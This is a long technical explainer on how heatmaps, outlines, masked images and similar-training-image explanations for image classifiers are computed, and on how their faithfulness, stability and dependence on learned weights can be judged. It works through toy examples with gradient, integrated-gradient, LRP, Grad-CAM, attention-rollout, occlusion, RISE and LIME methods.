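# Explaining image classifiers with heatmaps, outlines, masked images and similar training images: what each can and cannot show

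## What are the four kinds of explanation, and what would make one correct?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "malignant", along with a score for every possible label. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic with settings learned from labelled pictures. No programmer writes the rule that leads from picture to label, so the label comes without a reason, and a doctor or engineer who wants one needs another way to get it. Researchers and software companies offer four kinds of picture as explanations. A heatmap colours the parts of the image that supposedly mattered most to the prediction. An outline draws a line around those parts, and a masked image hides everything else. The fourth kind shows the unaltered image beside the training images that most resemble it.

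These explanations are all easy to read, but it is much harder to determine whether one is correct, partly because people mean different things by "correct".

### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The pictures in the lecture slides for Stanford's computer vision course CS231n (2025) are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, which the classifier turns into ten class scores, one per label. The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a number called a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant. Lecture slides by Dhruv Batra give an example with only four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog score, calculated with its own weights, is 437.9, so the classifier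 chooses "dog". Training adjusts the weights until the right labels tend to get the highest scores on the training images. A last step usually converts the class scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The gradient of a class score measures, for every pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel's value rose slightly. In the four-pixel example, the gradient is the list of weights, so raising the second pixel by one unit lowers the cat score by 0.5, whatever the values of the other pixels. In a deeper network, the gradient differs from one picture to the next.

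Deeper networks stack many such stages, called layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's, usually with a step such as turning negative values into zero. Without such a step, the whole stack would reduce to one large weighted sum. AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, ends with two layers of 4,096 numbers each, followed by 1,000 class scores. The numbers a picture produces at a given layer are its embedding at that layer. Later layers use only those numbers, so they treat two pictures with nearly the same embedding as nearly the same picture.

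Two network designs often appear in research on explanations. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and repeatedly mixes information between patches, in proportions it computes from the image.

### Four pictures from one product

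Google has sold all four kinds of explanation in Vertex Explainable AI. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* divides them into feature-based and example-based explanations. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a feature-based explanation consists of the predicted label and an overlay that marks the pixels that contributed most to it. The product computes these contributions with either integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a baseline image to the real one, or XRAI, which pools such contributions over regions.

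How the overlay looks is a matter of settings. The guide Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings* gives two types: OUTLINES, the default, which shows regions, and PIXELS, which shows a value for each pixel. According to Google Cloud's *Class Visualization (1.144.0)*, a reference page for programmers, this choice applies only to integrated gradients. A separate setting governs how the original photograph appears. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* lists the options in full:

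- NONE, the default, which means no overlay (leaving the setting unspecified has the same effect).
- ORIGINAL, which puts the attributions, Google's word for the importance numbers, on top of the original image.
- GRAYSCALE, which puts them on top of a grey version of it.
- MASK_BLACK, which uses them as a mask to reveal the predictive parts of the image and hide the others.

An example-based explanation shows the stored images, typically from the training set, whose embeddings are closest to that of the new image. In Google Cloud's illustration, a model confidently mistakes a dark silhouette of a bird for a plane. The nearest training images are silhouettes of planes, which Google takes as a sign that the training set needs more silhouettes of birds. If the nearest images had been mostly birds, that would suggest to Google that the model could not learn the distinction even from rich data,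 and that a more complex model might help. Both interpretations are sensible guesses. Testing the first would mean retraining the model with more bird silhouettes, and testing the second would mean training a more complex model.

Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026, stopped adding features to it that day and will switch it off on 16 March 2027. Google points customers to two open-source libraries, SHAP and LIME, which compute importance scores for input features but do not retrieve training images. THE Journal's *Google Announces New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) reported that Vertex AI, the platform that included the product, is now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

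Heatmaps, outlines and many masked images all start from a saliency map, which gives each pixel or region a number meant to measure its importance to the prediction. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan and colleagues, 2013) computed these maps from the gradient of the class score. Captum, an explanation library from Meta, has one function that can draw the same array of importance numbers as a heatmap, a heatmap blended with the photograph or a masked image. If the array is wrong, every drawing of it is wrong in the same way, so an outline that agrees with a heatmap of the same array adds no evidence. Some masked images come instead from a direct search for a region that keeps the score high when the rest of the image is removed. Similar training images differ more from the other three kinds, because they are chosen by distances between embeddings and don't mark any part of the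 image.

### What "correct" can mean

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. They write about language software, but the same distinction applies to images. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. This may be worse than no explanation, because the judge will believe the stated reasons are the real ones.

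Jacovi and Goldberg also invent a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting parts of a text. When the answer is correct, the system highlights random meaningful words; when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users soon trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, and they make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. So neither users' approval nor their improved performance can establish that an explanation is faithful.

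*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven ways of making saliency maps for a classifier of breast MRI scans. On malignant scans, most of the maps that target a particular label marked the lesion, as a radiologist would hope. But when the researchers removed regions in the order each map ranked them, the model's confidence fell much faster for some maps than for others. Conversely, if a model relies on something irrelevant to the disease, a faithful map marks that thing. An engineer looking for faults in the model would want this map, but a clinician would learn nothing about the patient from it.

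Stability is how little an explanation changes when the image, the settings or the training run changes slightly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure one part of it, the response to small changes in the image. They take the largest difference between the explanation of an image x and the explanation of any image y within a small distance r of it:

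max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here f is the model and Φ is the explanation, a list of importance numbers. Lower scores are better, and an explanation that never changes gets the best possible score, zero. A method that draws the same red disc in the middle of every photograph would score zero, even though the disc gives no information about the model.

An explanation can also be faithful without being stable. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a single unit that outputs zero until its input passes 10 and then rises one for one. Its slope is 0 at an input of 9.99 and 1 at 10.01, so an explanation that reports the slope accurately has to jump between those two inputs. Whether an explanation should report the slope is a separate question, and Shrikumar and colleagues count such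 jumps as a defect of gradient methods. In practice, stability and faithfulness need not conflict. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging an explanation over slightly altered copies of the image, in moderation, often improved both.

The remaining criterion is that an explanation must depend on the learned weights. Everything a network learned from its training data is in its weights, so a picture that would look the same with random weights cannot be evidence of what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that traces contours without using a trained model. Its drawings closely resemble the output of some saliency methods, and they look plausible because contours tend to follow the objects people care about. They might even mark the right pixels for a model that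 relied on contours, but only by luck, since they would be the same for a model that relied on colour.

A heatmap can depend on the weights and still be wrong, though. For example, a perfectly faithful heatmap turned upside down still changes whenever new weights would change the original, but it marks the wrong places.

### Faithful in what respect?

Of the four criteria, faithfulness comes closest to what most people would call correctness, and it is the hardest to pin down. Yeh and colleagues treat an explanation as a set of predictions about the model. Change the image by some amount I, multiply each pixel's importance by the change in that pixel, and add up the products. The total should equal the change in the class score. Their measure, infidelity, is the average squared error:

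E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The best explanation depends on which changes (I) are included in the average. If each change slightly adjusts one pixel, the gradient has the least error. If each change sets one pixel to zero, the best explanation comes from the resulting drop in score. Two heatmaps of the same prediction can therefore disagree even though each has the least possible error for its own set of changes.

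Other measures start from a selected region instead of a number for every pixel. Comprehensiveness is the drop in score after removing the region, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else, and a small drop is good. Suppose a model gives "bicycle" a score of 1 when both wheels are visible and 0 otherwise, and an explanation marks only the front wheel. Removing that wheel and keeping only that wheel both lower the score from 1 to 0, so the explanation gets the best possible result for comprehensiveness and the worst possible result for sufficiency.

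Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of these three measures (infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness) can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They still treat faithfulness as one shared requirement, but one that leaves several choices open, such as which altered inputs to compare and how to combine the results. Whoever evaluates an explanation has to justify those choices by how the explanation will be used. That seems better than looking for a single true measure, but it means that anyone who reports that a method "is faithful" should also say which test they used.

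*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) finds no consensus on what saliency maps are for, and criticises the usual tests for neglecting contrastive questions. "Why dog?" and "why dog rather than wolf?" may well have different answers for the same photograph. Definitions also vary for explanations by example, according to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties researchers want explanations to have. A row of similar training images may correctly show which embeddings lie closest and still mislead a viewer who thinks those images caused the prediction.

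Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will always be wrong on some input. They would therefore rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than simply whether it is faithful.

### A classifier with two ears

For a real network nobody knows the full answer against which to check an explanation. A toy classifier small enough to understand completely gets around this. Let x1 be 1 if a cat's left ear is visible in the picture and 0 if it is not, and let x2 do the same for the right ear. The "cat" score is

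f = min(1, x1 + x2)

that is, the sum of the two values, capped at 1.

| Left ear (x1) | Right ear (x2) | Cat score (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula also gives a score for values between 0 and 1, which can represent a partly hidden ear. Either ear is enough under this rule, whereas the bicycle model needs both wheels.

The rule is simple, but a saliency map can't express its "or" because it assigns only one number to each ear. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, one assumption behind the usual tests of heatmaps is that different parts of the input contribute independently. That assumption fails for the two-ear classifier, because what one ear adds depends on whether the other is visible. Shrikumar and colleagues used a two-input network with the same behaviour in 2017. They called the behaviour saturation, meaning that once one input has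 raised the output to its maximum, the other can add nothing more.

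## How is a heatmap computed from a model's gradients and internal activity?

The two-ear classifier gives "cat" a score of 1 when both ears are visible, yet several of the best-known saliency methods assign each ear a value of zero. These methods all use the network's gradients or the numbers its layers compute (its activity), and the toy classifier makes it fairly easy to see what each method measures.

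### Gradients

The simplest method, the one in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, draws the gradient itself. A network computes the class score S layer by layer. Software can then go through the layers in reverse, multiplying slopes as it goes, to get the gradient. Programmers call this backpropagation, and one backward pass covers every pixel at once. A colour pixel has three values, so the map keeps the largest of the three slopes:

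M(i, j) = max over c of |∂S/∂x(i, j, c)|

Here i and j are the pixel's row and column, and c is red, green or blue. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a bright spot marks pixels where a slight change would move the score a lot, either up or down. It doesn't show how much of the score came from those pixels.

The justification for using the gradient is that a curve looks straight from close up. Near one particular image, a deep network behaves much like the four-pixel classifier, with the gradient as its weights. But the gradient describes only small changes to the image. At (1, 1), the two ears add up to 2, and the score doesn't change until the sum falls below 1. This flattening, called saturation, makes the gradient zero for both ears, so the map is blank even though only the ears affect the score.

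Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the pixel's own value:

xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

In the four-pixel classifier, the products are 11.2, −115.5, 2.4 and 4. The classifier added these same terms to its constant to get the cat score. According to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), each product in a deeper network estimates how the score would change if the pixel's value went to zero. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to zero, which is false for the two-ear classifier, where each ear gets 1 × 0 = 0.

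Multiplying the gradient by the input also mixes the photograph into the heatmap. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) notes that a sharp edge in the photograph can leave an edge in the product even where the gradient has none, and that a pixel with a value of zero is always zero in the product. If zero stands for black, a black ball on a white background will be missing from the heatmap even when the network recognises it correctly.

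SmoothGrad itself addresses a different problem, the speckled look of raw gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues took two images that no person could tell apart, moved from one to the other in tiny steps and tracked the gradient at a single pixel. It fluctuated sharply, although the network gave the right label at every step. They therefore average the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

M(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂S/∂x, evaluated at x + noise

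The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best-looking maps came from a σ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies changed little. In effect, the map shows the gradient of the average score over slightly noisy versions of the photograph. But Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye, and they allow that the speckle might be accurate, because the network might rely on scattered pixels.

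SmoothGrad helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to move some copies of the image off the flat part of the score. In the two-ear classifier, the noise would have to lower the sum of the ears from 2 to below 1. With σ = 0.2, this happens in about one noisy copy in 5,000, so each ear gets 0.0002 on average. A run with 50 copies would nearly always give both ears exactly zero.

All these maps are class-specific, because S is the score of one class. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, a photograph contains a monkey and a spoon, and a good map for "monkey" should concentrate on the monkey. The gradient of the class probability would be less specific, because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. That gradient therefore mixes evidence for the monkey with evidence against the other classes. Sometimes a user does want to contrast classes. To see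 why a model answered "dog" rather than "wolf", they can take the gradient of the dog score minus the wolf score, which equals the difference between the two gradients.

### Integrated gradients and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get past the flat region by starting somewhere else. They choose a baseline image x′, usually black, and follow a straight line from it to the real image x. With a black baseline, the line consists of the same photograph at every brightness from zero to full. They average each pixel's gradient along the line and multiply it by the distance that the pixel's value has travelled:

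IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′)

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. In practice, software approximates the integral by averaging 20 to 300 gradients.

For the two-ear classifier with (0, 0) as the baseline, both ears have the value α at stage α, so their sum is 2α. The slope for each ear is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that. The average slope is ½, so each ear gets (1 − 0) × ½ = ½.

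The two halves add up to 1, which is also the change in score from the baseline to the image. This will happen for any network and any image. Consider one small step along the line, from α to α + dα. Each pixel changes by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dα, and the score changes by that amount times the pixel's slope, added up over all pixels. The steps together make up the entire change in score. Integrated gradients adds up the same products pixel by pixel instead of step by step, so the total has to be the same:

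Σ IGᵢ = S(x) − S(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It means that each number is a share of the change in score, which is not true of a plain gradient. Most networks have a baseline with a score near zero, and with that baseline the shares add up to nearly the whole score.

Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it. Giving the left ear 3 and the right ear −2 would also satisfy it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that completeness gives one equation with as many unknowns as input features. The path from the baseline to the image determines how the total is divided. A path that reveals the left ear before the right ear would give them 1 and 0, which also satisfies completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable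 inputs equally.

Even so, one could reasonably divide the credit differently. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, much like the bicycle model, which needs both wheels. If the inputs rise in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the entire line. The Shapley value, which averages each input's contribution over every order of revealing the inputs, gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but that each set fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

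The choice of baseline matters just as much. From (0, 1), with only the right ear visible, integrated gradients gives both ears zero. These zeros correctly describe the change from this baseline, since the score was already 1 and revealing the left ear added nothing. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero because they don't change along the line, so the black ball disappears from this heatmap too.

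Newer methods still use SmoothGrad and integrated gradients as components. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) applies both to wavelet coefficients, which describe an image by its patterns at different scales. The resulting map can separate fine texture from broad outlines at the same place in the image.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

A ReLU is the unit that turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In ordinary backpropagation, the signal travels back through a ReLU only if the unit's input z was positive on the way forward. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, add a second condition, that the returning signal g must also be positive:

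signal passed back = g if z > 0 and g > 0, otherwise 0

They named this guided backpropagation and used it to visualise what activates individual units in a network. It produces sharp pictures but, as they say, does not compute a true gradient. The quantity it displays is hard to name, but roughly, a pixel lights up if some chain of positive influences connects it to the output, even if it also has negative influences. Adebayo and colleagues found that the pictures hardly change when random numbers replace the learned weights.

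Guided backpropagation can produce different heatmaps for two networks that always give the same output. For example, the two-ear classifier can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). The signal that comes back to this ReLU is −1, so guided backpropagation discards it, and both ears get zero. The formula ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) gives the same score whether the ears are visible, hidden or partly hidden. With this version, a signal of +1 passes back through the first ReLU, while the −1 at the second is discarded, so both ears get 1. Sundararajan and colleagues require methods to give the same attributions in such a case, a condition they call implementation invariance. Plain gradients and integrated gradients satisfy it.

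Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the score instead of the slope. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed it as a way to break a prediction down into contributions from single pixels. The class score counts as the relevance of the output, and each unit hands its relevance back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they supplied. If unit i supplied zᵢⱼ (its activity times the connecting weight) to unit j, a common version of the rule is

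Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)), where zⱼ is the sum of everything supplied to j

A unit with a relevance of 8 and inputs of 3 and 1 passes back 6 and 2. If the inputs are 3 and −2, they nearly cancel, and with ε = 0 the unit would pass back 24 and −16. Setting ε to 1 reduces these to 12 and −8, but they add up to only 4, so half the relevance is lost. Apart from such losses, the relevance in every layer adds up to the class score. *What is relevant in a text document?* calls this layer-wise conservation, which amounts to completeness at each layer. Positive relevance supports the class and negative relevance counts against it.

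LRP is a family of rules, and one heatmap may use several of them. For instance, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the rule above, with ε = 1, in the final layer of its tissue classifiers and a different rule in the convolutional layers.

*Not Just a Black Box* explains that this rule gives the same numbers as gradient times input when the network is made of ReLUs and ε is negligible. The two ears therefore get zero again, and the whole score goes to the constants built into the network. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids this by comparing each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline image. In the first version of the two-ear network, the ReLU's input goes from 1 at the baseline to −1, and its output goes from 1 to 0. The output changes half as much as the input, so DeepLIFT uses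 a ratio of ½ where backpropagation would use the slope of 0. Each ear gets one half after a single backward pass, which takes much less computation than integrated gradients. However, Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and LRP can both give different attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input.

### Grad-CAM

The methods above assign a number to every pixel. *Grad-CAM* (2016) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, which holds a small grid of numbers for each of many channels. A channel is the response to one learned pattern, and its grid shows roughly where in the image the pattern appeared. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), weighted these grids by the weights of the final layer, but it worked only for networks that average each grid before the final layer. Grad-CAM gets its weights from gradients and so needs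 no such design. It has four steps:

1. For each channel k, average the gradient of the class score over all Z cells of the grid: aₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p), where Aₖ(p) is the channel's activity in cell p.
2. In each cell, multiply every channel's activity by its weight and add up the products: Σₖ aₖAₖ(p).
3. Replace negative sums with zero.
4. Stretch the grid to the size of the photograph, a step called upsampling.

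For example, a model might have two channels on a 2 by 2 grid of cells, one responding to pointed ears and the other to dog collars. The "cat" score is the ear channel's total activity minus the collar channel's total activity, so their weights are 1 and −1.

| Cell | Ear channel | Collar channel | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
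| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The cat score is 4 + 1 + 0 − 3 = 2. The collar at the bottom right lowered the score by 3, but the heatmap shows that cell the same way as the empty one beside it. Without the collar, the score would be 5 and the heatmap would be the same. Grad-CAM therefore shows the net support for a class at each location, but leaves out locations that count against it.

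Upsampling makes the result look more precise than it is. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked networks that often reduced images of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. A Grad-CAM map then contains only 49 numbers, each covering an area of 32 by 32 pixels, and the smooth colours in between are interpolated. Upsampling also relies on each cell mainly holding information about the part of the image beneath it. In two of the networks tested, every cell draws on the whole image through a simplified form of attention, and the peak of the map often missed the object.

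Averaging the gradient in the first step treats each channel as equally relevant everywhere in the image, as Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM*. This may work for an object that fills the frame, but a small lesion affects the gradient in only a few cells, so averaging dilutes its effect.

HiResCAM, which *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduced, skips the averaging. It multiplies activity by gradient in each cell and only then adds up the channels:

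H(p) = Σₖ Aₖ(p) × ∂S/∂Aₖ(p)

Suppose the ear channel's gradient varies from cell to cell, perhaps because ears are more informative in some positions than others. The activities and the collar channel's gradient of −1 stay the same.

| Cell | Gradient of ear channel | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM before step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 4 × 2 − 0 = 8 | 4 |
| Top right | −1 | 2 × (−1) − 1 = −3 | 1 |
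| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 × 2 − 3 = −3 | −3 |

The average gradient of the ear channel is still 1, so Grad-CAM's map is the same as before. It marks the top right cell as support for "cat", although the activity there lowered the score by 3. The HiResCAM values are right here because this network has only one layer after the grid. The score is therefore a weighted sum of the activities, and HiResCAM returns the terms of that sum, much as gradient times input did for the four-pixel classifier. The HiResCAM paper proves that the values are right for every convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of all the activities. If the network averages each channel over the grid before that layer, the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree up to a constant factor.

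Neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is exact when the model has more layers after the grid. SVD-Fusion CAM breaks the gradients down into spatial patterns and keeps the few strongest, which makes Grad-CAM and HiResCAM the two extremes of a range.

### Attention in vision transformers

A vision transformer offers another number for every patch, its attention weight. Each patch's list of numbers is a token, and the original design adds one more, the class token, from which the final layer computes the class scores. Attention weights are the proportions in which each layer mixes information between tokens. The attention that token i pays to token j is

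Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where q and k are lists of d numbers, called queries and keys, that the layer computes from the tokens. The weights in each row are positive and add up to 1. A layer does this several times in parallel, in what engineers call heads. Last-layer attention takes the class token's row in the final layer, usually averages it over the heads and draws the result as a heatmap.

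By the final layer, however, the patches have already exchanged information. Attention rollout tries to trace it back by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers:

R_L = ½(A_L + I) R_(L−1), starting from R₀ = I

The identity matrix I represents a shortcut that lets each token keep its own content, and rollout assumes this shortcut counts for half. Suppose a transformer has two patches and two layers. In the first layer, patch 1 attends only to patch 2, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In the second, the class token attends only to patch 1. Last-layer attention alone puts all the weight on patch 1. Rollout gives each patch a weight of one quarter and leaves one half with the class token, so the two patches look equally important.

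Neither formula depends on the class being explained. The network computes its attention weights once for all classes, before the final layer turns the class token into scores. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, the attention map is the same for "cat" as for "dog", so it can't show why the model chose one over the other.

Attention weights also leave out what a token passes on. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) write one head's output for the class token as a sum over patches. Each term is the patch's attention weight times its value, which is a list of numbers. A patch whose value doesn't affect the "cat" score contributes nothing to it, even if the patch's attention weight is large. Jeanneret and colleagues consider attention maps partial and insufficient clues to a decision.

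Gradient-weighted methods make attention maps specific to a class. They typically multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, so attention that doesn't affect the "cat" score drops out of the "cat" map. Poolpol and colleagues tested three such methods on their breast MRI classifier. Grad-SAM weights attention maps by the class gradients, gradient attention rollout includes the gradients in the layer-by-layer product, and GMAR uses them to weight the attention heads. Making the maps class-specific may matter little in practice, since the GMAR maps did about as well when Poolpol and colleagues averaged them over all classes.

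Grad-CAM also works on transformers, with some adaptation. The usual approach arranges the patch tokens in a grid and treats each position in a token's list of numbers as a channel. In the original vision transformer, only the class token feeds the final layer, so the patch tokens leaving the last block have a gradient of zero. Nishankar and colleagues therefore take the patch tokens from the start of that block. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists other choices, including attention matrices and the outputs of several intermediate steps. Two heatmaps labelled "Grad-CAM" may show different quantities, so a reader needs to know which layer and which numbers went into each.

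### Which methods lead on transformers now

Studies from 2026 differ on which method is best. In the tests by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the strongest class-specific methods. Part of their lead came from the class information, since neither kept a clear advantage over plain attention once the researchers averaged its maps over the classes. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that on a small transformer, Grad-CAM did no better than a random map, while ordinary rollout did well. On a second dataset, rollout did worse than RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image. Nishankar and colleagues ranked methods on eight networks by how often the map's peak fell inside a box around the object. The rankings had an average correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

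Most of the newer methods fix a known fault in an older one. BiCAM, from *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), shows evidence for a class and also the evidence against it, which Grad-CAM removes in its third step. AttnLRP extends relevance propagation (LRP) to attention. A transformer multiplies attention weights by values. Because the network computes both from the image, the older LRP rules don't specify how to divide the relevance between them, so AttnLRP gives half to each.

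Many current transformers have no class token and merge patches between stages, so the grid shrinks. Nishankar and colleagues could apply rollout and AttnLRP to only one of the seven transformers in their benchmark. *HiLRP* (2026) adds relevance rules for the merging steps. Without such rules, relevance fell to exactly zero in the deeper layers of four networks and more than tripled in a fifth network, so the values no longer added up to the score. The paper concludes that every earlier method fails on at least one family of transformers.

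Jeanneret and colleagues change the network instead of the explanation method. In their Hindered Transformer, patches never exchange information, and the class token only adds up what it receives from each patch. The class score is therefore a sum of patch contributions, which the heatmap displays directly. The design loses some accuracy, and the method can't explain a classifier already trained in the usual way.

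## What can be learned by hiding parts of the image?

Gradients show only how tiny changes to the image affect the classifier's score. Hiding part of the image and running the classifier again shows the effect of a large change. Most methods of this kind need a photograph, a class, and any classifier that returns a score for altered copies of the photograph. They differ in which parts they hide and in how they turn the scores into a map.

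### A sliding grey square

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph in regular steps, recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, and drew the results as a heatmap. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the classifier predicted "tennis ball" instead. In a photograph of a car, the most active channel in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the output was most sensitive to a wheel. So a strong response inside the network does not reliably show what the prediction depends on.

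The number of runs depends on the step size. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) tested a square of 64 by 64 pixels that moved across images of 224 by 224 pixels in steps of 8 pixels. That makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs, plus one for the unaltered photograph.

In the two-ear classifier, hiding either ear leaves the score at 1, so both ears get zero, as they did from the gradient. Yet hiding both would remove the whole score. A square large enough to cover both ears would show this, but the map would then also mark whatever lies between them. The bicycle model has the opposite problem because it needs both wheels. Hiding either wheel removes the whole score, so each wheel gets 1, and the two add up to twice the actual score.

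### Random masks

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides many places at once:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and switch each cell on or off with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the photograph, blending neighbouring cells smoothly, and crop it at a random offset.
3. Multiply the photograph by this mask, which darkens the "off" areas to black, and run the classifier.
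4. After N masks, average the masks, giving each one a weight equal to its score.

The value of pixel p is

S(p) = (1 / (N × E[M])) Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(p)

where x ⊙ Mᵢ is the masked photograph and E[M], the average mask value, is ½. Apart from the blending, this is the mean score over the copies in which the pixel was visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one convolutional network, VGG16, and 8,000 for another, ResNet-50. They chose coarse masks because switching pixels on and off separately would allow far too many combinations to sample well, and because scattered black pixels can disturb the score in their own right.

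Suppose the masks hide each ear of the toy cat independently, half of the time. RISE gives each ear a value of 1, because the score is 1 whenever that ear is visible. It gives a patch of background the average score over all masks, which is 0.75 because a quarter of the masks hide both ears. RISE finds the ears that the small square missed, but a pixel with a value of 0.75 can have no effect on the score. Only the differences within the map are informative, and sampling noise can obscure them. Halving the noise takes four times as many masks, and Petsiuk and colleagues show some maps that remained noisy.

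In one of their examples, ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" marked the one black sheep, while the map for "sheep" marked the white ones. They suspect that the training data contained few black sheep. This is plausible, but the map can't confirm it.

### A linear fit over segments

LIME, one of the two libraries that Google now recommends, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It first divides the photograph into segments, each a connected patch of similar pixels. It then greys out random sets of segments, runs the classifier on every altered copy and fits a weighted sum to the scores:

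g(z) = w₀ + Σₖ wₖzₖ

Here zₖ is 1 if segment k is visible and 0 if it is grey. The fit minimises the squared error Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) gives more influence to copies closer to the original. The output is the list of weights wₖ. Ribeiro and colleagues kept at most ten segments and displayed those with positive weights, greying out the rest. For a photograph of an acoustic guitar that Google's Inception network had labelled "electric guitar", the display suggested that the fretboard was responsible.

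According to Agarwal and Nguyen's *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), the standard implementation divides the image into 50 segments and makes 1,000 altered copies of it. In 2016, explaining one Inception prediction took about ten minutes.

LIME's explanation of the two-ear classifier depends on π. If all four combinations of visible and hidden ears count equally, each ear gets a weight of ½, with a constant of ¼. The fitted sum then predicts 1.25 when both ears are visible and 0.25 when neither is, and it is wrong by ¼ in all four cases. If each hidden ear cuts a copy's influence to a tenth, the copy without ears hardly counts, and each ear's weight falls to 0.09. Making the explanation more local therefore gives it the same problem as the gradient, because the classifier's output is flat near the original image.

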